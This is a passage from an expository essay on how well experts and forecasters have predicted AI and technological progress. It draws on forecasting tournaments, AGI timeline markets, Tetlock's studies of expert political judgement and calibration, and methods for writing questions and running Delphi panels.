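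Experts were less accurate than superforecasters on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Green hydrogen, which is made with renewable electricity, cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts had also expected faster progress in AI than the superforecasters did, and on AI their forecasts were more accurate.

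Individual forecasters, expert or not, failed to beat two very simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. This is partly because many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. These methods do very well on such questions, but they would have missed the Olympiad result.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. It may also have been slightly more accurate than assuming no change, but it did not beat extrapolating the trend. Suppose three people give an event chances of 20%, 60% and 90%, and it happens. Their scores (squared errors, so lower is better) are 0.64, 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.27, while their median forecast of 60% scores 0.16. Taking the median helps when people's errors point in different directions, but when nearly everyone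 errs the same way, as they did over the Olympiad, the median is wrong too.

The correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, so accuracy did not show whose long-term views to trust, as the organisers had hoped it would. A correlation would have been hard to detect with only 38 questions and so little difference in accuracy between the groups. For now, neither people who fear extinction from AI nor people who dismiss the danger can cite the tournament's best forecasters in support.

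### The 2016 survey of researchers

In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. For each task the researchers gave the number of years until it had a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. Levermore (2023) checked the median answers six and a half years later. He estimated that the researchers had expected about nine of the tasks to be feasible by then, and judged that AI had done ten.

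The researchers got the total right but were less good at predicting which tasks AI would manage first. Their median forecasts were that AI would play the video game Angry Birds better than people by 2020 and write good Python code by 2026. When Levermore checked in February 2023, AI could write the code but could not yet beat people at Angry Birds. In general, AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in writing and programming, and more slowly in games and robotics. They had given eight of the tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within five and a half years. Four of those had become feasible, as had six of the 24 they thought less likely.

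Levermore calculated a Brier score of 0.21 and called the experts "pretty accurate". Someone who gave every task a 31% chance would also have scored 0.21, since 10 of the 32 happened, although nobody in 2016 could have known that 31% of the tasks would happen. His method was somewhat harsh on the experts. If they had given a task a 10% chance within three years and 50% within ten, he used the 10% figure rather than estimating one in between.

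Levermore then tested whether a simple correction would have improved the forecasts. The score would have worsened to 0.27 if the researchers had forecast that every task would take 1.5 times as long, and to 0.29 if they had shortened their forecasts by the same factor. This suggests that they were not generally too optimistic or too pessimistic about AI. But he graded the forecasts three months after ChatGPT came out, and grading them today could well show that progress was faster than the researchers expected.

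### The State of AI Report's yearly predictions

The investor Nathan Benaich's annual State of AI Report ends with predictions for the next twelve months, and the following year's edition grades them. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly right ones. The latest batch did worst on full hits, with two out of ten.

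It is hard to say whether 48% is good. The predictions carry no probabilities, so they can't be given a Brier score, and nobody else forecast the same events. Benaich's team also chooses predictions that would be surprising if they came true, such as the collapse of a particular takeover. The team grades its own predictions but publishes a reason for each verdict so that readers can dispute it.

Many of the predictions that missed were right about the direction of events but too early. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. This was wrong as of 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. A 2023 prediction that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model also came true after its deadline.

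The 2026 edition's last prediction is simply "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that it has no definition of AGI. OpenAI has already announced that AGI has begun by its own definition, so the graders could mark their own prediction correct even if nothing further happens.

### How the dates for AGI have moved

Forecasting platforms define the terms in their questions, and users can revise their answers at any time, so the forecasts show how opinion has changed. The best-known question is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which opened in August 2020. To count, a single system must pass several demanding tests, including a two-hour conversation in which judges try to expose it as a machine.

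According to Sarma and colleagues, estimates on questions of this kind went from about 50 years away to about five by 2025. Most of that change came early. The Decoder reported an estimate of January 2026 on a companion question about "weakly general" AI, which sets a lower bar. That was about 25 years sooner than forecasters had expected in early 2020. By October 2025, the estimate had moved later, to August 2027.

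The main question has since moved both ways:

| When | Median date for general AI | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | April 2030 | About 5 |
| October 2025 | October 2033 | 8 |
| Late 2026 | April 2030 | About 3½ |

In early 2025 the middle half of the Metaculus forecast ran from October 2026 to April 2038. Both later medians fall well inside that range, so people who had planned around it would have had little to change, while those who had planned around the median would have had to add three and a half years in the autumn of 2025 and remove them a year later.

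Nobody can score these dates until the event happens, but how they change is some evidence of their quality. A forecaster who has fully accounted for what she knows should not be able to predict the direction of her next revision. A run of revisions that brought the date 25 years closer suggests that forecasters were slow to take in what they were seeing. The later swings suggest that they overreacted to a few months' news, though real news may have justified the changes.

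Other groups give later dates. In spring 2026, a small Manifold market using the same criteria as Metaculus forecast general AI in 2036. That figure is an average, which a few very late guesses can make years later, whereas the Metaculus figure is a median. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which used a different definition, reports a median of 2050 from a large panel of experts and 2047 from superforecasters, assuming general AI arrives this century.

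### Are forecasters biased, or only inaccurate?

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with events. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take between six and eighteen. These results make it tempting to move experts' predicted dates earlier, but that adjustment depends on their forecasts being reliably too late.

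Todd is not a neutral judge, since he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But he includes his own large errors. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also gave AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by the end of 2027. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. In a December 2024 survey of over a thousand AI researchers, the median predicted date for such a result was about 2054.

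Not all forecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress. Epoch AI analysed forecasts for 2025 from 421 people. Most of them worked or studied in AI, and half of the group expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were close on four of five capability tests, though too optimistic on one of those four.

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
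|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

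Among the 421 forecasters, those who expected AGI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. A good result one year also did not guarantee a good result the next. Ajeya Cotra came third, but in January 2026 she made a time-horizon forecast that by March she was calling much too conservative.

The most famous predictions have mostly been too early, the opposite error from the panels'. The website AI Forecast Ledger tracks the boldest public claims about AI, and only one of the first five to come due was correct. The other four were too early, including Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five claims chosen for their boldness aren't evidence about forecasters in general, but they help explain why many people believe AI is overhyped while the panels keep being surprised. Progress has also been slower than in the scenario *AI 2027*.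 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on its numerical predictions was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%.

The direction of the error depends on the forecaster, the subject and the date. Since 2022, panels have underestimated how fast language models would improve. The researchers surveyed in 2016 predicted advances in robots and games too early, as the tournament's experts did with hydrogen. Making every predicted date earlier would have improved the forecasts of the Olympiad and worsened those of the 2016 survey. A planner has good grounds to shift a panel's median earlier if the question is about a test that AI developers are working hard to pass and scores are already climbing, but the evidence does not support doing so for questions about robots, factories or armies.

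### From capabilities to effects

The last two rows of Epoch AI's table are the only ones about what happened outside the laboratory, and they contain the largest proportional errors. The forecasters underestimated the companies' revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern about threefold. Out-of-date information explains some of the revenue error, because the survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion when the actual rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew nearly fivefold. Even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion.

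Revenue measures how much AI people are buying, which is closer to deployment than to a societal effect. Forecasters have so far done well on the societal effects themselves. Todd notes that most expected no large change in economic output or employment by now, and there has been none. They may have understood how slowly firms reorganise, or they may just have made the safe forecast that next year will look like this one. We can't tell which from their record until there is a large change in output or employment.

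The accuracy of the State of AI Report's predictions also varies by subject. With half credit for partly correct predictions, those up to 2024 scored 75% on the AI industry's products and behaviour, 63% on research, and 38% on both geopolitics and investment. The geopolitics and investment scores are based on four predictions each, so they could easily be due to chance. But they fit the older record, in which forecasters were better at predicting devices than what people would do with them.

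Nobody has yet shown that people who are good at forecasting AI's test scores are also good at forecasting its effects on society. The 2022 tournament will provide a better test when its next questions come due in 2030. They include the share of people in the rich countries of the OECD who are working or looking for work, and the share of American output that comes from software and information services. Another is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance of that at 1%, and experts put it at 9%.

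## Why experts are wrong more often than they expect

Kahn and Wiener expected 90 or more of their hundred innovations to arrive by 2000, and about 45 did. They knew a great deal about technology but trusted their own forecasts too much. The best-known measurements of this kind of error come from politics and economics, where the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' forecasts for nearly twenty years and compared them with what happened.

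### Tetlock's political experts

Tetlock ran his first forecasting tournaments in the mid-1980s and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. According to WNYC, he recruited 284 people from politics, universities, business and journalism and asked them to forecast events inside and outside their own fields. Typical questions, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, included whether inflation would rise, fall or stay the same, and whether there would be open war on the Korean peninsula.

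Each question had three possible outcomes. Collins's *Expert Political Judgment* gives the example of GDP growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert divided ten points among the three, so 7, 2 and 1 meant probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. Each question therefore produced three probabilities, which is probably why some accounts of the study count 28,000 forecasts and others more than 82,000. Tetlock then scored each person on calibration and on how well they distinguished the outcomes that happened from those that did not.

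When Tetlock had experts forecast which of three outcomes would occur, they were only slightly more accurate than someone who gave each outcome a one-third chance. He compared that strategy to a chimp throwing darts. The experts were less accurate than simple rules that assumed recent trends would continue. Neither years of experience nor working in the relevant field made them noticeably more accurate, according to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. They were also overconfident. Tetlock said in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that events they called 90% likely happened about 70% of the time.

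Tetlock grouped forecasters by how they thought, calling them hedgehogs or foxes after the Greek poet Archilochus, who wrote that the fox knows many things but the hedgehog knows one big thing. Hedgehogs explain events with a single theory, which may be free-market, socialist or environmental, while foxes draw on several ideas and are wary of big ones. Foxes were significantly more accurate, according to Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*.

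Knowing more can make a hedgehog a worse forecaster. In a *New Yorker* review of the book, reprinted in part by Isegoria, Louis Menand wrote that the more facts an expert has, the more she can use to support a pet theory. Someone convinced that AI always beats expectations can treat every new test score as confirmation and every failed office project as a delay. Someone convinced that AI is a bubble can treat the failed projects as confirmation and explain away the scores. A warning sign is an expert who interprets every result as support for the same theory.

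According to Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't*, the better known experts were and the more often journalists quoted them, the less reliable their predictions tended to be. Tetlock blames the way the media choose their guests. Someone who confidently predicts a fundamentalist coup in Saudi Arabia makes better television than someone who lists the forces on each side and concludes that probably nothing much will change, even though the second guest is usually the better forecaster.

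### Objections to the harsh reading

Michael Gove, a British minister who campaigned to leave the European Union, used the book as a reason to doubt the many experts who opposed him. The study supports this less than its reputation suggests, because the experts easily beat a comparison group of Berkeley undergraduates that most accounts leave out. Collins calls the students' forecasts truly woeful. A government that asks the public instead of its experts should expect worse forecasts.

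The economist Bryan Caplan objects to Tetlock's choice of questions. In *Tackling Tetlock*, on his blog Bet On It, Caplan points out that Tetlock left out questions a typical expert would find too easy, to avoid annoying his volunteers with "dumb questions". An economist therefore got no credit for being able to predict the effect of a price ceiling. Caplan accepts that experts are overconfident about controversial questions, but argues on Econlib (2005) that this does not show they are overconfident about the core findings of their fields. His objection matters less for AI, because most questions about its effects are controversial.

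Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedgehogs* (2011) describes one defense of the hedgehogs, that people with a strong theory do best at conditional forecasts, such as how much GDP would change after a large stimulus. That may be true, but Tetlock's critics mostly had the approval of other academics rather than data like his.

Tetlock rejects the comparison with chimps as a summary of his findings, and he later found experts who did much better. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored some forecasts left over from the original project, all of which could be checked by 2022. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had asked small groups how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to 40 borders.

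Specialists in nuclear proliferation clearly beat the other participants. They also beat a rule that assigned every country the rate at which such countries actually went nuclear, though nobody could have known that rate in advance. Specialists in borders and secession did no better than anyone else. With only 15 nuclear specialists and nine border specialists, the exact sizes of these differences mean little. But the results are evidence against the claim that long-range expert forecasts are always worthless.

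### Ranges that are too narrow

If an expert gives ten ranges and says she is 90% sure of each, about one should miss. Experts forecasting the costs of energy technologies missed considerably more often than that. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested earlier forecasts for six technologies against actual costs in 2019. The experts' 90% ranges were generally narrower than ranges from simple models, which assumed that costs would keep falling with time or with the amount built, and they contained the true cost much less often.

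CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports that the middle forecasts for 2019, from both experts and models, were too high for five of six energy technologies because costs fell faster than expected. The six are not independent tests, since government support for clean energy pushed many of the costs down together.

A survey about COVID-19 allows a more exact count. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts, mostly statisticians, disease modellers and doctors, and 2,086 members of the public for four forecasts for the end of the year (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021). Participants also gave ranges that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer, so about three-quarters of the ranges should have contained it.

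| Forecast for the end of 2020 | Outcome | Experts' median | Experts whose range held it | Public whose range held it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | About 6.4 million | 4 million | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infected, worldwide | 4.6 | 10 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infected, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 57% | 20% |

The public was far more overconfident than the experts. Even members of the public who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test gave ranges that contained the correct answer only 10% to 27% of the time.

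People make their ranges too narrow partly because they stay close to the first answer that comes to mind. Psychologists can change that answer by mentioning a number. People asked whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000 think of Mercedes and then give a high estimate. People asked about $30,000 instead think of Volkswagens and give a lower one. Both groups are confident and deny that the first question affected them.

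A reader can check a forecaster's range against recent surprises. Many forecasters in Epoch AI's survey expected AI companies' revenue to double or triple in 2025, but it grew nearly fivefold. If a range for next year's growth would have missed last year's by a wide margin, it needs a good explanation.

### Missing feedback

Some experts do make excellent snap judgements. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns can spot a dangerous infection before the blood test shows it, and fire commanders can sense that a building is about to collapse. The psychologist Gary Klein studied such people, while Daniel Kahneman showed how often intuition fails. They worked together for several years to find out where they disagreed, and found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) conclude that intuition deserves trust only when the situation contains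 reliable clues to what will happen and the expert has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them.

A burning building meets both conditions. The stock market fails the first, because traders would already have acted on any public information that reliably predicted a share's price. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasting in the same group and call it "simply impossible". The forecasts of Tetlock's nuclear specialists suggest this is too sweeping. Weapons programmes take years and leave evidence, so some political questions have reliable clues even 25 years ahead.

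Forecasters of AI's effects mostly fail the second condition. A researcher who predicts next year's test scores learns next year whether she was right, but if she predicts what AI will do to employment by 2040, she may retire before she finds out. Kahneman and Klein say that professionals often become overconfident when success at a task with good feedback gives them confidence in a related task with none. Financial analysts, for instance, may be good at judging whether a company will succeed but not whether its shares are underpriced.

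People can also fail to take in the feedback they do get. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, the training school's results showed that his unit's assessments were nearly worthless, but he still felt sure about each new candidate. Once Tetlock's experts knew what had happened, they misremembered the probabilities they had given, as Menand recounts in *Everybody's an Expert*. In a 2025 experiment that Sarma and colleagues describe, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools than without them, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Newer tools may well give a different result, but the programmers' mistake is a reason to distrust people's reports about productivity that nobody has measured.

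How sure an expert sounds is a poor guide to whether she is right. A better guide is how many similar forecasts she has made and been able to check against what happened. Experts who forecast AI's effect on a national economy have usually not been able to check any.

### The inside and outside view

An expert can reason from the details of the case in front of her, which is called the inside view, or start with what happened in similar cases, which is called the outside view. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions by professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas, for outcomes such as exam results and reoffending. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information. Meehl thought the professionals did badly partly because they ignored base rates,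 which are how often an outcome occurs in similar cases.

Knowing more details can even make a forecaster more overconfident. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce* (2017) reports a test in which researchers forecast whether other laboratories could repeat published experiments. The researchers were more overconfident about the studies they knew best, and were generally no more accurate than trainees. The paper suggests the inside view as an explanation, though it also found hints that the most cited researchers forecast better. *Past speculations of the future* describes a similar pattern in large surveys about future technology in Germany and Austria in the 1990s, where the people who rated themselves most knowledgeable were also the most optimistic.

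The inside view is easiest to recognise when an argument leaves out the record of similar cases. An expert may explain at length why a hospital's AI system will cut waiting times, with details about the software, the staff and the budget, but never mention how many earlier systems in hospitals cut them.

The outside view can fail too, because the past may be a bad guide. The energy models relied entirely on past rates of progress, and they also underestimated how fast costs would fall. Experts do poorly when asked to forecast costs directly, but one promising method combines the two views by asking them only about things they can judge. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026), experts rated how complex a technology's design was and how much each installation needed customising. The researchers then used the record of technologies with similar ratings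 to estimate how much its cost was likely to fall. When they tested the method on solar and wind power, the ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100%.

### Customers, regulators and enemies

Engineers know what a device can do, but its effects depend on people they may know little about. For example, Quartz reported in 2021 that the price of solar power had fallen faster than experts forecast, but that climate politics and opposition from established energy companies had still kept renewable energy from spreading as fast as it could have. A forecaster who predicted the price correctly could easily have overestimated how many panels people would install. What drives adoption also differs from country to country, according to *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* (2025), so success in one market is weak evidence about the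 next.

Regulators, insurers worried about liability, unions, and managers who would have to reorganise their departments can all slow the adoption of AI. In war, the enemy also tries to make the forecast wrong. If engineers find that a drone hits 80% of its targets on a test range, the other side will respond to its use in battle by hanging nets, jamming signals and building decoys, and the engineers haven't measured how well those work.

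A weapon's own users can be just as hard to predict. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, one of the most advanced ships in the US Navy, shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake. Nobody would have expected this from the ship's specifications. In response, the Navy funded research into how people make decisions under stress.

Readers can spot this mistake by listing everyone who would have to cooperate or might resist, and checking whether the forecaster has considered them. Klein's "premortem" is a quick way to draw up the list. Team members imagine that their plan has already failed disastrously and spend two minutes writing down why, and then the leader and everyone else read out their reasons. People find more problems when they treat the failure as certain, and they are freer to voice their doubts.

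### Interests

People who sell a technology have reasons to predict that it will arrive soon. In 2016, Ford, General Motors and Volkswagen all forecast driverless cars by 2020, according to Arthur D. Little's *Take off or trough*, but none of them was selling one by then. AI companies raise money, hire researchers and win customers based on what they expect their models to do. This fits Todd's finding that the heads of these companies were too optimistic about AI when most other groups were not optimistic enough.

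Interests can also affect the evidence that other forecasters use. OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who wrote them learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score. The specially tuned version of Llama 4 that Meta submitted to a public ranking differed substantially from the one it released. Sarma and colleagues, who describe both cases, add that outside testers often measure substantially lower scores than developers report. They also warn that forecasters and AI laboratories share friends and incentives, so forecasts that agree may contain the same mistake.

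Experts' interests can also discourage bold predictions. An expert who says that a price will fall by 80% in ten years risks "getting laughed out of the room", as an energy researcher told Quartz, even though the price of solar power had fallen that fast. Academics and officials with a reputation for caution to protect may therefore forecast too little change.

A forecaster's stake in a forecast is a reason to check it, but does not show that it is wrong. Tetlock and colleagues suspected that nuclear specialists would exaggerate the risk of proliferation because their careers depended on that risk. The specialists did overestimate it, but by less than people with no such stake. Readers can check a forecast by asking what the forecaster would gain or lose if people believed her, and whether anyone with the opposite interest gives a similar number.

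### Forecasts that change what they predict

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about people can change the outcome it predicts, an effect called reflexivity. Moore's law is the standard example in technology. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular pace. Chip companies came to treat the trend as a target, and the industry's association used it as the baseline for its planning. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew that it would fall behind if it failed to keep pace. The forecast's accuracy therefore reflects both Moore's insight and decades of effort to make it come true.

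A self-fulfilling forecast can give its author false confidence. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was infecting them, and his predictions would have looked very accurate. AI forecasts can be self-fulfilling in a milder way, if a prediction of rapid progress attracts the investment that produces it.

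If people act on a warning, they may prevent the event and make the forecaster look foolish. Suppose an analyst says there is a 60% chance that AI-assisted hackers will shut down a country's power grid within five years. The government spends heavily on protection, and the grid stays up. Her Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.36, while a colleague who said 10% scores 0.01.

The outcome may give no evidence about which of them understood the danger better. Suppose the analyst was right that the risk would have been 60% without protection, and that the spending cut it to 10%. The grid then had a 90% chance of staying up. It had the same chance if her colleague was right that the risk was only ever 10%, so its survival can't help anyone choose between the two accounts. If the spending had cut the risk only to 30%, the grid's survival would be slight evidence against her account. Someone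 who had thought the two accounts equally likely should then give hers a 44% chance.

Real cases are just as hard to judge. Recchia and colleagues note that only 37% of published forecasts for the 2014 Ebola outbreak came within 50% of the actual number of deaths, and that four of seven "best case" forecasts were too high. The forecasts may have been exaggerated, or they may have helped to save lives by prompting foreign governments to send money, medical staff and troops. The nuclear specialists' warnings about Iran raise the same problem. The specialists' lead over the others grew when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had built a bomb by 2022, but it disappeared when they instead rescored them as if there had been a nuclear war.

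This gives forecasters a convenient excuse, and they have others. Tetlock's experts said they had been almost right, or wrong only about the timing, as Scientific American's *Journalist Chris Mooney Is Wrong, Again, about "Experts"* recounts. A forecaster's claim that a warning worked is credible only if someone responded to it in a way that could plausibly have prevented the event. The claim is more credible if the event happened somewhere that ignored the warning. Analysts can also protect themselves in advance by giving two probabilities, one if the government acts and one if it doesn't. Only the forecast whose condition is met can be scored, but nobody will mistake the other for a failed prediction.

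### Inaccuracy and overconfidence

In 2016 the best political experts gave Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance of winning the presidency, and the most confident gave her 95% or more. She lost, so all of them scored badly. But a single miss doesn't show that the experts who said 70% were overconfident.

Tetlock's 25-year study measured the two faults separately. In the table, calibration error is the average squared gap between the probabilities people stated and how often the events happened, so zero is perfect. The baseline for the last column is the Brier score of someone who gave every case the same average rate. The column shows how much of that score each group eliminated by telling likely cases from unlikely ones.

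| Forecasters | Brier score | Calibration error | Improvement from telling cases apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear specialists | 0.034 | 0.002 | 59% |
| Others, on nuclear questions | 0.057 | 0.003 | 30% |
| Border specialists | 0.097 | 0.002 | 26% |
| Others, on border questions | 0.092 | 0.002 | 30% |

The border specialists' Brier score was almost three times the nuclear specialists', but the two groups were equally well calibrated. The border specialists found their subject harder to predict, and their probabilities reflected that. Good calibration was easier here than it would be for AI, since most of the events were unlikely and 65% of the answers were zero.

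The COVID-19 experts gave ranges that were much too narrow, but their typical estimate of infections was off by a factor of about three, compared with about 26 for the public. It would have been sensible to use their estimates but widen their ranges.

An expert who is unsure can be useful if she states accurately how unsure she is. Suppose a defence ministry asks her about ten AI weapons that a rival might field by 2035, and she gives each a 30% chance. She can't say which will appear, but if she is well calibrated, the ministry can plan for about three. If she had given each a 90% chance, the ministry would have paid for defences against nine.

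## Writing the questions and collecting expert judgements

Before a ministry can use experts' probabilities in its planning, someone has to write the questions, choose who answers them and combine the answers. Each step can shift the final forecast, sometimes by decades, even with no new evidence about AI.

### Turning a claim into questions

A question writer can make the claim "AI will transform war by 2030" scorable by splitting it into questions about capability, deployment and effect, each with a date, a data source and resolution criteria. The thresholds below are invented.

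| Stage | Question | Data source | Resolution criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | By 31 December 2030, will a drone find and hit a moving vehicle in at least eight of ten test flights, with its radio and satellite navigation jammed and nobody steering it after launch? | Reports that NATO countries' defence test agencies publish by the end of 2031 | All ten flights must belong to one trial. Manufacturers' announcements do not count. |
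| Deployment | By 31 December 2030, will the US armed forces have received at least 50,000 drones that can attack without an operator? | US defence budget documents published by the end of 2031 | Count deliveries, not orders. |
| Effect | In the deadliest war between states in 2030, will such drones destroy more than a quarter of the armoured vehicles lost? | The Uppsala Conflict Data Program's death counts, to choose the war; three named analysts, to estimate the share | Yes if at least two analysts put the share above a quarter. Cancel if no war between states causes 1,000 battle deaths that year. |

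Armies keep many tests secret, so the answer to the first question could be no even if such a drone exists. An expert has to estimate the chance that a test succeeds and that a test agency publishes the result. The third question needs human judges because the Uppsala programme counts deaths in wars but does not record which weapon destroyed which vehicle.

The cancellation rule makes the third question a forecast conditional on a large war between states in 2030. Without the rule, an expert who expected no such war would answer close to zero, and a reader might mistake her answer for doubt about the drones.

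Decision analysts check a draft question by imagining a clairvoyant who can see the whole future but can't ask what the writer meant. The question is ready if she could answer it yes or no. Even experienced writers can fail this test. Metaculus had to cancel 30 of the 327 questions in its spring 2026 tournament for AI forecasters.

A single threshold also hides large differences between experts. An expert who expects drones to cause 20% of the losses and one who expects 1% would both call "more than a quarter" unlikely. Asking about 5%, 25% and 50%, or for a range, would distinguish them. Asking the same questions about 2027 would also give the experts some feedback before 2030.

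### How wording changes the answer

The clearest case of a wording effect comes from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2025. They asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median date was 2047. They asked others about every occupation instead of every task, and the median date was 2116.

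Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The date for all occupations should therefore be no later than the date for all tasks, but it was 69 years later. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because the researchers told people in both cases to consider only what would be feasible. The order of the questions might explain it. Before asking about all occupations, the researchers asked about particular jobs, such as surgeon, and had people name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of one of the hardest jobs to automate may well give a later date.

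Grace and colleagues also found that people gave later dates when asked how likely the event was by a certain year than when asked for the year in which it would reach a certain probability. Anyone who cites 2047 without 2116 is therefore reporting an answer that depends partly on what the researchers believed and partly on which question they were asked.

The background figures given with a question may also affect the answers. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked what share of American working hours generative AI would assist in 2030, and told respondents that the current figure was 2%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) notes that a later version of the source for that figure put it at about 4.1%. The experts' median forecast was 18%, and we don't know what they would have forecast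 if they had seen the higher figure.

### A question that its authors misread

LEAP's organisers also misreported one of their own results. They first wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the organisers had actually asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of what had happened.

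A predicted share of votes is different from a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 95% sure that the candidate will win. Suppose one panellist gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. Her best prediction of the share choosing "rapid" is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%. Another panellist, who is certain that progress won't be rapid but expects 24% of the panel to say it was, gives the same answer.

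The institute corrected its report to state that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". It had a good reason for the question's odd wording, because votes can be counted in 2030 and there is no objective measure of whether progress was "rapid". But people may not have noticed what they were being asked. The question was three and a half pages long, and at least one superforecaster on the panel said he had misread it. It would have been safer to ask two short questions, one for the panellist's own probability and one for the vote, and to score only the second.

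Another problem was that even in the slowest scenario, household robots could make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes by 2030. Panellists who expected less than that still had to choose "slow", and seeing these scenarios may have made them think that a lot of progress was normal.

### The Delphi method

The simplest way to collect expert judgements is to put some experts in a room, but the most senior or most talkative person can sway everyone else. Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to avoid this. Experts answer the questions separately and anonymously. The organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons given for unusual ones, and the experts can revise their own answers. This usually continues for several rounds.

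Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer used the method in 1964 for RAND's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*. Their six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Over four rounds of questionnaires, panelists whose predicted dates were far from the rest had to defend them or move them closer.

Nearly all the expert forecasts in Mullins's study came from this 1964 report, and only 10 of 61 came true near the expected date. Anonymity could not give the panels knowledge that none of their members had. Pressing people to explain why they disagree is also risky, because some will move towards the median just to save trouble, making the answers look more certain when nobody has learned anything.

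Delphi groups tend to be more accurate than a simple average of separate answers. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments in 1999 and found that Delphi did better in 12 comparisons, worse in two and equally well in two. Most such experiments used questions with known answers, so they are weak evidence about forecasts for 2040. But if a ministry is going to consult a panel anyway, anonymous rounds with written reasons are an easy improvement.

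### Mixed panels and markets

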